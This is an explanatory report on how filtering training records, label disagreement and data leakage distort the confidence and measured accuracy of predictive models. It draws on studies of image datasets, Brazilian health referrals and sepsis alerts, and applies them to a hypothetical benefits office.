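Even flawed records can be useful. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (Kertész, 2021) reports that removing 8 to 15% of the training images as problematic lowered performance by 1.5 to 2.5%. The paper's discussion gives a smaller loss, of 0.5 to 1.5% after removing 5 to 15%. According to Kertész, performance fell because a picture with the wrong label still helps a network learn visual features. Northcutt and colleagues had found a moderate improvement after removing up to 10% of the same dataset, so the outcome probably depends on the model and on which pictures are removed. A logistic regression on benefit records doesn't learn visual features, but its estimates also become less certain with fewer records.

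Kertész settled on a gentler clean-up that relabelled 8.6% of the training images and removed 3.7%. An image was relabelled only if all eight models used as detectors flagged its old label as wrong. Three networks trained on the cleaned data were 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the same designs trained on the original images. Both versions were tested on a cleaned test set, from which Kertész had removed images that most of the models got wrong. Cleaning the test set alone had raised the measured accuracy of the networks trained on the original images by 5.9 to 7.7 points. Comparing the old networks on the original test set with the new networks on the cleaned one would therefore overstate the benefit of cleaning the training data, because most of the gain came from the easier test set.

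### Checks and records for each removal

An office should test the model on an unfiltered set of cases. It may correct wrong labels in that set, provided reviewers check all the cases or a random sample, not only those where the model disagrees with the label. It can't use the same cases to calibrate the detector or to choose how many records to remove. After any removal, the office has to retrain the model and check its calibration again, since filtering changes the share of errors in the training data. It should also train a model after removing the same number of records at random, as Northcutt and colleagues did, to see whether removing the records the detector picks works any better.

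Before deleting flagged records, a person should inspect a random sample of them. Kertész lists the lack of this check as a limitation of the ImageNet clean-up, because automatic removal can also delete valid but unusual images. If 58 of 100 inspected records are wrong, the share among all flagged records is probably between 48% and 68%. It is also worth sampling each small group separately, because a detector that removes 2% of all applications could remove every application from foster carers.

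The office should keep removed records in a separate store so that it can restore them if the detector proves faulty or staff misread a rule. For each removed record, a log should list the original label, the model's score, the reason for removal, the detector version and the name of the person who approved it. The office should also count removals by group and by label. Without this information, someone investigating a bad decision two years later couldn't tell whether the office never had cases like the claimant's or had removed them.

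### Cases that deletion cannot supply

Koh and Liang deliberately created a gap of this kind in the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, which they used to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many of the children in the test data. Influence functions revealed the cause. For a child the model had misjudged, each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction as any other patient. The model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child.

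Three of those four records were harmful, even though all of them were true. Deleting the three would leave only one child, who had not returned, and no evidence that one in eight had. Correcting the model required restoring the records of the 20 missing children.

Rotterdam's fraud model had a similar gap, with too few people under 27 in its training data. To correct their share by deletion alone, the city would have had to cut its 12,707 records to about 750, and it would still have had only 52 young people's records to train on.

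## How removing difficult cases creates false confidence

Removing records from training data can do harm even when those records are accurate. If an office deletes the cases that are hardest to predict, the remaining cases are easy to classify, and a model trained on them learns to assign high confidence to almost every prediction.

Suppose the invented office also wants to predict which appeals will succeed. It has records of 1,000 past appeals, half of them successful.

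| | With new evidence | Without new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 350 | 150 |
| Failed | 150 | 350 |

A model trained on all 1,000 appeals estimates a 70% chance of success for those with new evidence and 30% for the others. Its predictions are correct for 70% of appeals, which matches its confidence. The office then removes the 30% of successful appeals with the lowest estimates and the 30% of failed appeals with the highest. Among the remaining appeals, all those with new evidence succeeded and all those without it failed, so the retrained model's estimates are close to 100% and 0%. It makes the same predictions on new appeals as before and is still right 70% of the time, but its confidence is now almost 100%.

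If the office filters its held-out appeals the same way it filtered the training data, the model will be right about all of them and look perfectly calibrated. Abstention fails too, because with a minimum confidence of 0.8, the model trained on filtered appeals would decide every appeal itself, while the model trained on all the appeals would pass every one to a person.

### Datasets built on agreement

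Hard cases can also disappear before anyone trains a model, because the people labelling them disagreed. The students who labelled CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures, had this instruction: "It's worse to include one that shouldn't be included than to exclude one". Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, worked out what such a rule does to the data. In this simplified account, $S$ people label each case independently, and the dataset keeps the case only if they all agree. If each person says "error" with probability $p$, the share of the kept cases with the label "error" is

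$$\frac{p^S}{p^S+(1-p)^S}$$

With three reviewers, the rule has these effects:

| Chance that one reviewer says "error" | Cases kept | Kept cases labelled "error" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

A model trained on the kept cases learns a score of 0.93 for the middle row. That score is correct for a test set built by the same rule, but far too high for live applications that a single reviewer decides, because the reviewer will say "error" only 70% of the time.

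Aitchison used this account to explain why Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible versions of a network, often classify benchmark pictures better when developers artificially reduce the networks' uncertainty. If labellers have already thrown out the doubtful pictures, the ordinary method allows for more doubt than the remaining pictures warrant. Aitchison tested this on pictures of galaxies, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other contained the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Reducing the uncertainty cut the error rate about threefold on the high-agreement galaxies but changed it by only about 20% on the random ones.

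Agreement among labellers is probably only part of the explanation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) repeated some of Aitchison's experiments and concluded that the theory is not accurate enough to explain the effect alone, as Aitchison had already acknowledged. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) proposes a broader explanation and also argues that standard benchmarks have essentially no data uncertainty. Benefit records have a lot of it, so a method that performed well on benchmark images may be much too confident about claimants.

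### Noisy classes and clean classes

A model's confidence depends on how consistent its training labels are, while its accuracy depends on the cases it is later used on. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, showed this with CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes. In 50 of the classes, they gave each training picture a 30% chance of receiving a random label. They left the other 50 classes and all the test labels unchanged. In a separate experiment, they reduced the number of training pictures per class from 500 to 50 in half of the classes.

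| Classes | Answers that were right | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% label noise | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| Clean labels | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| 50 pictures per class | 39.6% | 72.8% |
| 500 pictures per class | 84.1% | 90.9% |

The model was underconfident about the noisy classes and overconfident about the clean ones, though only by 1.3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for a model with unlimited data and two kinds of input, confidence equals one minus the share of noisy labels in the training data, and accuracy equals one minus the share in the test data. Such a model is therefore overconfident when its training data are cleaner than live cases. The same arithmetic applies when the "noise" is real variation between similar cases. If filtering reduces the share of surprising outcomes in the records from 30% to 5%, the model's confidence rises to 95%, but it will still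 be wrong about 30% of live cases.

In these experiments, having too few records did far more damage than having clean labels, putting confidence 33 points above accuracy. Filtering that removes much of a small group can cause both problems, because the remaining records are few and unnaturally clean.

### When training and live data get different cleaning

An office cannot filter live cases as it filters old ones, because every claimant needs an answer. It may also change how it cleans incoming data without retraining the model. In *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, Nevin (2025) studied such mismatches with over 6,000 models that predicted people's ages from US census records or the prices of Airbnb rentals. Nevin cleaned the training and test data separately for missing values and, for the rentals, outliers and duplicates, using 98 combinations of methods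 for the Airbnb data and three for the census data.

Measured performance often depended more on how the test data were cleaned than on how the training data were cleaned. On the Airbnb data, every gradient-boosted model did better on test sets without the incomplete rows than on any test set with the gaps filled in. On the census data, deleting incomplete rows gave the worst results. An office therefore cannot predict whether cleaning will raise or lower its results, and it cannot fairly compare two models tested on differently cleaned data. In Nevin's experiments, such a comparison could make the worse model look better.

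Cleaning the training and test sets the same way did not guarantee the best result. For random forests, which average many decision trees, the best cleaning method for the training set differed from the one used on the test set in 93 of 98 cases. This does not necessarily contradict the medical simulations in which mismatched handling of missing values damaged calibration. Nevin measured the accuracy of numerical predictions, and a model can be accurate on average and still give misleading probabilities.

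Removing ambiguous examples from a test set has a more predictable effect. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) trained a program to find pedestrians in street pictures, with and without the examples on which people would probably disagree. Removing these examples from the test set improved both versions' scores on every measure, although neither version had changed. Removing them from the training set raised precision but lowered recall, especially for people partly hidden behind other objects. Such people are often hard to label, so filtering out ambiguous examples removes a disproportionate number of them.

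Schwirten and colleagues still recommend removing highly ambiguous examples, provided someone first inspects a sample to see which kinds of case would be lost. In benefit records, those might be separated couples who share an address or people with several short jobs, and an office needs its model to avoid overconfident predictions about these claimants.

Automated cleaning can hurt fairness for a similar reason. Nevin cites a 2023 study by Guha and colleagues that found this harm and also found that missing values are more common in disadvantaged groups. In the census data, deleting every incomplete row would remove 6.8% of white people, 9.8% of Black people and 13.9% of Asian and Pacific Islander people. A model trained on the remaining rows also couldn't learn whether incomplete answers are linked to the outcome, even though future applicants will still leave gaps.

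### Instance hardness

Some researchers remove hard cases on purpose. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Valeriano, Marzagão and colleagues combine this with abstention and test the result on Brazilian health records.

Their measure of difficulty is instance hardness, the average probability that several models give to the wrong answer:

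$$\text{hardness}=\frac{(1-p_1)+(1-p_2)+\dots+(1-p_m)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of learning methods, and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the probabilities they assign to the record's label after training on other records. The study used seven methods, including logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network, because one method's weaknesses might make an ordinary case look hard. An appeal that succeeded without new evidence has a hardness of 0.70 if the seven models assign success an average probability of 0.30. Its hardness would be the same if the appeal had actually failed and a clerk had recorded it as a success. Hardness alone cannot distinguish recording mistakes from unusual cases or from outcomes that the features do not determine.

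The method has five steps:

1. Split the training data 70:30 and calculate the hardness of each record in the larger part.
2. Remove the hardest share of each class. This share is the filtering threshold, $T_f$, and the researchers tried values up to 50%.
3. Train a boosted-tree model on what remains and calibrate it with Platt scaling.
4. Test it on the smaller, unfiltered part, abstaining whenever confidence is below the rejection threshold, $T_r$.
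5. Repeat this for five random splits, choose the two thresholds with the lowest average cost, and train the final model on all the training data after filtering.

The cost is

$$\text{Cost}=4(1-F_1)+R+(1-C)$$

$F_1$ combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes. $R$ is the share of cases on which the model abstains, and $C$ is its mean confidence. The weight of 4 makes predictive performance four times as important as either abstention or confidence. But higher confidence lowers the cost whether or not it is justified. A rise of 0.10 in mean confidence lowers the cost as much as deciding another 10% of cases, even if the model's answers stay the same.

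The researchers built three datasets from routine health records and chose thresholds for each:

| What the model predicts | Training records | Test records | $T_f$ | $T_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a dengue patient needs hospital care | 29,920, from 2023 | 14,345, from 2024 | 10% | 0.94 |
| Whether a doctor authorises a specialist referral | 19,355 | 2,151, chosen at random | 35% | 0.82 |
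| Whether a hospital patient with COVID-19 dies or stays over 14 days | 1,432, from one hospital | 185, from another | 31% | 0.88 |

None of the test sets were filtered, so the results show how the models would do on ordinary cases.

### The referral results

Brazil's public health service has too few specialists to see every patient family doctors refer. A second doctor reviews each referral and may refuse it because the patient doesn't need a specialist or the referral contains too little information. The model learns to predict this decision from the patient's details and the family doctor's written description, which a language model converts into 1,024 numbers.

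Valeriano and colleagues publish recall and acceptance rates for each class but not overall accuracy, so we calculated the accuracy figures below from those rates and each class's share of the requests. Doctors authorised 56.7% of the requests and refused 43.3%. With all the training data and no abstention, recall was 0.796 for authorised requests and 0.591 for refused ones, so accuracy was 0.567 × 0.796 + 0.433 × 0.591 = 0.71.

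| Setting | Requests decided | Decisions that were right | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no abstention | 100% | 71% | 60% |
| Filtered data, no abstention | 100% | 70% | 95% |
| All data, with abstention | 31% | 87% | 87% |
| Filtered data, with abstention | 92% | 71% | 97% |

The model trained on all the data was underconfident on average. Filtering out the difficult cases raised its confidence by 35 percentage points without making it more accurate. The unfiltered model's confidence also closely matched its accuracy on the requests it decided rather than abstained from. It was correct on about 87% of them, and its mean confidence was 87%.

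With filtering and abstention together, the model decided about 1,977 of the 2,151 test requests. If its mean confidence of 97.3% had been justified, it would have been wrong about 53 of them. It was wrong about 568. Abstention without filtering left about 88 mistakes in 662 decisions. (A "mistake" here means disagreement with the reviewing doctor, who may also have been wrong.)

The filtered model's confidence scores had some value, since the model would have been wrong on nearly half of the roughly 174 requests on which it abstained. But most of its other mistakes had confidence above 0.82, so the abstention threshold could not prevent them.

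### The same pattern in other data

These are the results of the same calculation for the other two health datasets and for a public benchmark on how molecules affect living cells. Each entry lists accuracy, then mean confidence.

| Setting | Dengue | COVID-19 | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no abstention | 77%, 87% | 70%, 71% | 80%, 81% |
| Filtered data, no abstention | 77%, 96% | 70%, 94% | 79%, 94% |
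| All data, with abstention | 88%, 96% on 38% of cases | No cases decided | 91%, 88% on 49% of cases |
| Filtered data, with abstention | 80%, 99% on 84% of cases | 74%, 97% on 87% of cases | 80%, 96% on 91% of cases |

Filtering alone made every model more confident without improving the accuracy of any of them. The dengue model was overconfident even before filtering, perhaps because 2024 was an epidemic year and a smaller share of the patients in its test set needed hospital care.

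Valeriano and colleagues also tried many combinations of thresholds on the COVID-19 training data. With 10% of the records removed, the $F_1$ score rose to nearly 0.8 as they raised the confidence threshold. With 40% removed, it stayed around 0.7 at every confidence threshold they tried. They describe the heavily filtered models as more stable, but this stability is a fault for abstention, because a higher confidence threshold is useful only if the answers that pass it are more often right.

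### The likely cause

Calibration should have corrected the inflated scores. Valeriano and colleagues calibrated with Platt scaling, but they describe fitting it by cross-validation on the training data after filtering. Cross-validation tests each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts. Filtering had already removed the hardest cases from every part, so the scaling would have fitted scores to outcomes that were unusually easy to predict.

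In the appeals example, the same procedure would leave scores near 1 unchanged, because every appeal with such a score in the filtered data succeeded. Fitting the scaling to unfiltered appeals would lower those scores to about 0.70. The 2025 paper reports no such comparison for the Brazilian models, so this explanation remains an inference, though it fits the method and the pattern of results.

The cost function then made the inflated confidence look like an improvement. On the referral test results, the cost is 1.62 for all data without abstention, 1.37 for abstention alone and 1.28 for each of the two filtered settings. Without the confidence term, all four costs lie between 1.22 and 1.25, and the combined setting has the highest. The paper's statistical comparison of methods across six datasets also uses this cost, but Valeriano and colleagues call that evidence weak because there are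 so few datasets.

### The case for combining the two steps

Valeriano and colleagues argue for the combined setting mainly because it handles far more cases than abstention alone. Abstention alone would leave doctors with 69% of referral requests, while the combined setting would leave them with 8%. The researchers consider this the best balance between performance and workload, and they note that users can change the weights in the cost function. On the dengue data, the combined setting also raised accuracy from 77% to 80%. Among the patients it classified, it identified 90% of those who needed hospital care, compared with 86% for the ordinary model on all patients.

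An office can also handle more cases by lowering the rejection threshold on an unfiltered model. With a threshold of 0.82 instead of 0.94, the unfiltered dengue model decided 75% of cases and was right on 82% of them. The combined setting made a similar trade-off, deciding 84% of cases and getting 80% of them right, but its mean confidence was more inflated, at 99% compared with the unfiltered model's 93%. Filtering looked more useful on the COVID-19 data. The combined setting was right on 74% of the cases it decided, while an unfiltered model with a threshold of 0.58 was right on 70% of a slightly larger share. But the test set had only 185 patients, so that gap is about six people.

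For referrals, the combined setting made about 1,315 more decisions and 480 more mistakes than abstention alone. An official might accept this to shorten a queue, but would need to see the true error rate first. About a quarter of the model's approvals and a third of its refusals went against the doctor's decision, yet its mean confidence of 97% could lead an official to think it had decided only the easy requests. A wrongly refused patient can appeal with more information, but treatment may start later. Wrong approvals use appointments that other patients need more.

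Valeriano and colleagues write that the public health service has begun using the model to authorise some referrals, in a closely monitored beta phase. They report no results from this use, and their accuracy figures come from old requests. The monitoring could show whether live decisions are any better.

### Keep hard cases and remove errors

*Machine learning for healthcare* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the same health data, proposes the two-step clean-up for when no expert on the data is available. In another of its case studies, the researchers worked with a specialist and used hardness to redesign a prediction problem, which improved both the data and the model. This suggests that hardness scores are better used to choose records for a person to review than to delete records automatically.

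The evidence supports filtering errors out of the training data, keeping cases that are hard but correct, and calibrating and testing the model on unfiltered data. Office staff can start with the records that have the highest hardness, repair or remove those whose recorded outcome is wrong, and keep the rest, even if they look strange.

When careful reviewers disagree, the office can keep all their answers. If two of three reviewers say "error", the record can enter the training data twice, as "error" with a weight of two-thirds and as "no error" with a weight of one-third, so that the model learns from the disagreement. Aitchison found support for this approach using CIFAR-10 pictures, each with labels from about 50 people. When a network trained on all the labels instead of one per picture, artificially reducing its uncertainty brought almost no further benefit.

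The calibration and test sets should each be a random sample of the cases the model will face, including incomplete and disputed ones. The office should then compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on all the test cases, and again on just those the model would decide. In the referral study, that comparison would have shown 97% confidence but only 71% accuracy.

Calibrating on unfiltered cases cannot undo all the effects of filtering the training data. Suppose appeals about clerical mistakes succeed 99% of the time. The filtered model would score them close to 1, just as it scores appeals with new evidence, which succeed 70% of the time. Rescaling could make the average score match the overall success rate, but both kinds of appeal would still get similar scores, so the model could not decide the first kind and pass the second to a person.

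## When very high accuracy is a warning

An office's old records may contain information that nobody has when a new application arrives. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make a useless model look almost perfect, even when the office tests the model on unfiltered cases.

Suppose the invented office's records have a field for the repayment letter's date. Staff send this letter only after they find an error, and they sent one in 290 of the 300 faulty cases. A model trained on these records needs only to flag any application with a date in that field. On old records it catches 97% of the errors, never flags a sound application and is 99.9% accurate. But the field is blank on every new application, so the model flags none of them and misses all 300 errors in the next 10,000. Its accuracy is still 97%, so an office that tracked only accuracy might not notice the failure.

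The model is also overconfident. Of the 9,710 old applications without a letter, 10 contained an error, so the model gives every new application about a 0.1% chance of error, when the true rate is 3%. Recalibrating it on old records would not help, because they contain the same field. Abstention would also fail, because the model is 99.9% confident about every new application.

### Eight kinds of leakage

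*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types in three groups. The examples here come from the invented office.

| What goes wrong | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean test set | No separate test cases | The office tests the model on the applications it trained on |
| | Preparing all the data together | It fills in missing earnings using all the records, then sets test cases aside |
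| | Choosing features on all the data | It picks the 20 fields that best predict errors in all the records, then sets test cases aside |
| | Duplicates | The same application is in both the training and the test data |
| Features that would not be available | Illegitimate features | The date of the repayment letter |
| Test cases unlike those in use | Testing on the past | The office trains on applications from 2025 and tests on those from 2023 |
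| | Related cases | A family's January application is in the training data and its June one is in the test data |
| | Biased sampling | The office tests on one city and uses the model nationwide |

Earlier researchers did not always count biased sampling as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates test results, and one of their examples is a study of autism that left out borderline cases. (Cleaning the test set like the training data, as in the appeals example, has the same effect.)

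Illegitimate features are hard to define in general. One medical study used blood-pressure drugs as a feature for predicting high blood pressure. Patients who take these drugs have already been diagnosed, so the feature makes prediction trivial for them and doesn't help with new patients. Only someone who knows how doctors prescribe, or how benefits staff fill in a record, can spot such a feature.

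### Small leaks and large ones

Two recent benchmarks measured how much some of these mistakes inflate a model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same test on eight datasets, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) did the same on 2,047.

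| Mistake | Average rise in AUC | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all the data together | About 0 | Both |
| Copying 20% of the test cases into the training data | 0.015 | Sharma |
| Choosing features on all the data | 0.019 | Sharma |
| Target encoding on all the data | 0.024 | Sharma |
| Choosing the model that does best on the test cases | 0.040 | Roth |
| Reporting the best of ten random starts | 0.045 | Roth |

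Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of its past cases. If the records contain only two applications from a postcode and one is a test case, that case's outcome makes up half of the average given to the model. In Sharma's experiment, the AUC rose by 0.059 when categories had about two cases each and by 0.006 when they had fifty.

These effects are much smaller than that of the repayment letter, which gives the model an AUC of 0.98 on old records and 0.5 on new ones. Neither benchmark tested fields that reveal the outcome, and Sharma warns that leakage in real projects can be far larger. A nearly perfect score on a hard problem is therefore more likely to come from such a field, or from having the same people in both the training and test sets, than from a mistake in rescaling. But a leak can also inflate a modest score, and an extra 0.04 could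 be enough to lift a weak model over an office's standard for adopting it.

### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers looked for errors in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and found leakage or related errors in 294 papers. A later count on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, updated in May 2024, reached 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined.

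The counts do not measure the share of all research that has leakage, because nobody drew a random sample of papers. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a minimum, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they call the later figure a likely "vast underestimate".

Kapoor and Narayanan also looked closely at civil war prediction, where several political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests, did much better than logistic regression. They found 12 papers on predicting civil war that tested their models on separate cases and shared all their data and code. Four had leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models did better. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in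 values, and one used features that stood in for civil war itself.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The older logistic regression models had been built to explain past wars rather than to make predictions.

Leakage can favour complex models because they are better at memorising particular cases. In Sharma's benchmark, duplicates raised the AUC of random forests by 0.026 and that of logistic regression by only 0.007. The damage from filled-in values is more surprising, because Sharma found that filling gaps using all the data made almost no difference. Sharma filled them with medians, which contain no information about any case's outcome. A method that estimates each missing value from the other fields can leak much more information about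 the outcome, especially if the outcome is one of those fields.

Nine of the 12 civil war papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models, which matters to any office with few positive cases. One of them tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUC of 0.85, but the plausible range was 0.66 to 0.95.

### Leaks that come from timing

Public bodies face some leaks that are rare in tidy research datasets. Ghani, Walsh and Wang, in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, list those they met most often in real projects. A field that copies the outcome is usually easy to find, they write, because the model performs perfectly. One that only approximates the outcome raises performance less and is harder to notice. Many of the others involve time:

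- Some data arrive late. If payroll reports reach the benefits office six weeks after payday, the old records contain them by the time the office trains a model, but a new application does not.
- The choice of records can depend on the future. An office might train only on people who were still claiming three months later, which it cannot know about a new applicant.
- Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the records, so the model learns from later cases and makes predictions about earlier ones.
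- People remember what happened. An analyst who knows that a rule change in March caused a wave of errors may choose fields that capture it, although nobody could have done so in February. Ghani and colleagues call this a grey area, because offices also want analysts to use what they know.

Timing may also have affected a model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released it in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). Researchers at the University of Michigan later measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). In other hospitals, the figure has ranged from 0.47,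 worse than guessing, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so an alert based on them can be correct and still tell the doctor nothing new. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, so the model could not gain accuracy this way. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives the use of antibiotics as one possible reason for the gap between Epic's results and those of other researchers.

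Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's definition was imprecise, though its analysis was not wrong. The hospitals also treated different kinds of patients.

Epic released a new version in 2022, and this time testing by Wong and colleagues supported the company's accuracy figures. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, the new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. When the researchers counted only predictions made before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90. All four health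 systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so these results may not apply to a hospital that skips that step.

Even with these AUCs, most alerts were false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. At the health system with the highest AUC, the figure was 20%, because fewer than 2% of visits there involved sepsis.

### How well can anyone predict a life?

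A score can also be suspicious because it is higher than any model could average with the available features. In the earlier appeals example, where new evidence was the only feature, no model can be right about more than 70% of new appeals on average. A reported accuracy of 95% would have to come from a leak or from an unusual set of test cases.

Real outcomes rarely have such a clear ceiling, but researchers have tried to estimate it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used survey data on US children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. The teams had 12,942 features and could train on 2,121 families. The organisers kept other families' outcomes secret for the final test.

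They measured success with $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everyone scores 0. A model can get high accuracy by always predicting the more common outcome, but it can't get a high $R^2$ that way. About 6% of families in the training data had been through an eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, so a model that predicted no evictions would be about 94% accurate on that data, but its $R^2$ would be slightly below 0.

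The best $R^2$ for school grades was 0.19, and results for the other five outcomes were also low. The winning models did only slightly better than a simple regression with four features chosen by an expert.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the remaining error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X)-E(Y\mid X))^2\big]$$

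The first term on the right is irreducible error, which comes from the data uncertainty described earlier: people with identical features $X$ can have different outcomes $Y$. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction $\hat f(X)$ and the true average outcome for people with those features. If 40% of applications with identical features contain an error, scoring them all 0.40 removes the learning error but leaves an irreducible error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which only different features can reduce.

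To see where irreducible error comes from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could watch him, to the basement, where he played video games. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. The interviews also did not turn up any small set of missing survey questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

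The six outcomes might have been unrepresentative, so in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average, and the median gain over a model with a single feature was 0.01. A few outcomes, such as household income ($R^2$ of 0.53), were much more predictable. However, the sample was small, and the researchers did not test newer methods such as tabular foundation models.

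*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. Some used government registers with training data on about four million people, and others used a survey with fewer than 1,000 usable training cases. The best $F_1$ score was 0.59 with the registers and 0.76 with the survey. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high $F_1$ easier to reach, but the survey model also made smaller errors when both models were tested on the same people. Much of its advantage came from a question about whether people planned to have a child.

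Sivak and colleagues also estimated an upper limit on accuracy. They simulated people whose age, relationship and plans were fully known, so that only chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception could cause errors. A model of this population reached an $F_1$ of between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the sample and on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The models of real people scored well below this range, so chance in reproduction explains only part of their error.

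Other kinds of data may improve predictions further. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models reading essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted these outcomes about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The best published result is therefore not a hard limit, but if a model beats it by a wide margin, its developers should be able to say which new information improved its accuracy.

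### Checking a surprising score

Leakage produces no error message. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), a paper about drones that recognise people's gestures, lists unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes as signs of it. An office that sees such signs can work through these steps:

1. Compare the model with a simple one and with published results on similar outcomes. DWP's Advances model did 2.9 times as well as chance, Rotterdam's about 1.5 times and the invented office's first model nine times. If 95% of a new model's flags were right when only 3% of applications contain an error, it would be doing 32 times as well as chance. Such ratios tend to rise when a model flags fewer people, so the comparison is fairest between models that flag a similar share.
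2. Find the fields that affect the scores most, and train a separate model on each one alone. If a single field gives nearly perfect results, it is the main suspect. Check blanks too, because the mere presence of a date can reveal the outcome.
3. Date every field. Write down when staff or another system fills it in and whether anyone changes it later, then rebuild each old record as it stood on the day of the decision. Leave out any field for which this is impossible.
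4. Split the records by time and by person. Train on older applications, test on later ones and keep each household on one side. If every claimant has two applications and the office picks a quarter of all applications at random for testing, about 75% of the test cases will have a partner in the training data.
5. Delete the suspect fields and retrain. Also delete any field that could replace them, since the amount of a repayment reveals as much as the date of the letter.
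6. Test the finished model on applications that arrived after the office built it. Store the scores before anyone knows the outcomes, and keep them from the staff who decide the cases. (A live trial can then show how staff use the scores.)

A large fall in accuracy at step 5 does not prove that a field was leaking. The Dutch survey models became much less accurate without data on people's plans to have children, but the survey had asked about those plans before the births, so using them was legitimate. The dates from step 3 are better evidence of a leak than the size of the fall.

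Even careful data splitting may not prevent every leak. Sivak and colleagues kept members of the same household in the same split, but still found a possible leak in how the Dutch statistics office identifies couples who live together without registering.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form for developers to justify the test set, the features and the match between test cases and real ones. They tried it on the four faulty civil war papers and found that it would have exposed the leakage in each. But a developer can fill in the form wrongly, and outsiders cannot check the answers without the data and code.

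### When a high score is real

Some models are nearly perfect because the task allows it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. A score close to 100% is possible here because a well-defined calculation has one correct answer, but a benefit application does not contain enough information to settle whether the applicant made a mistake.

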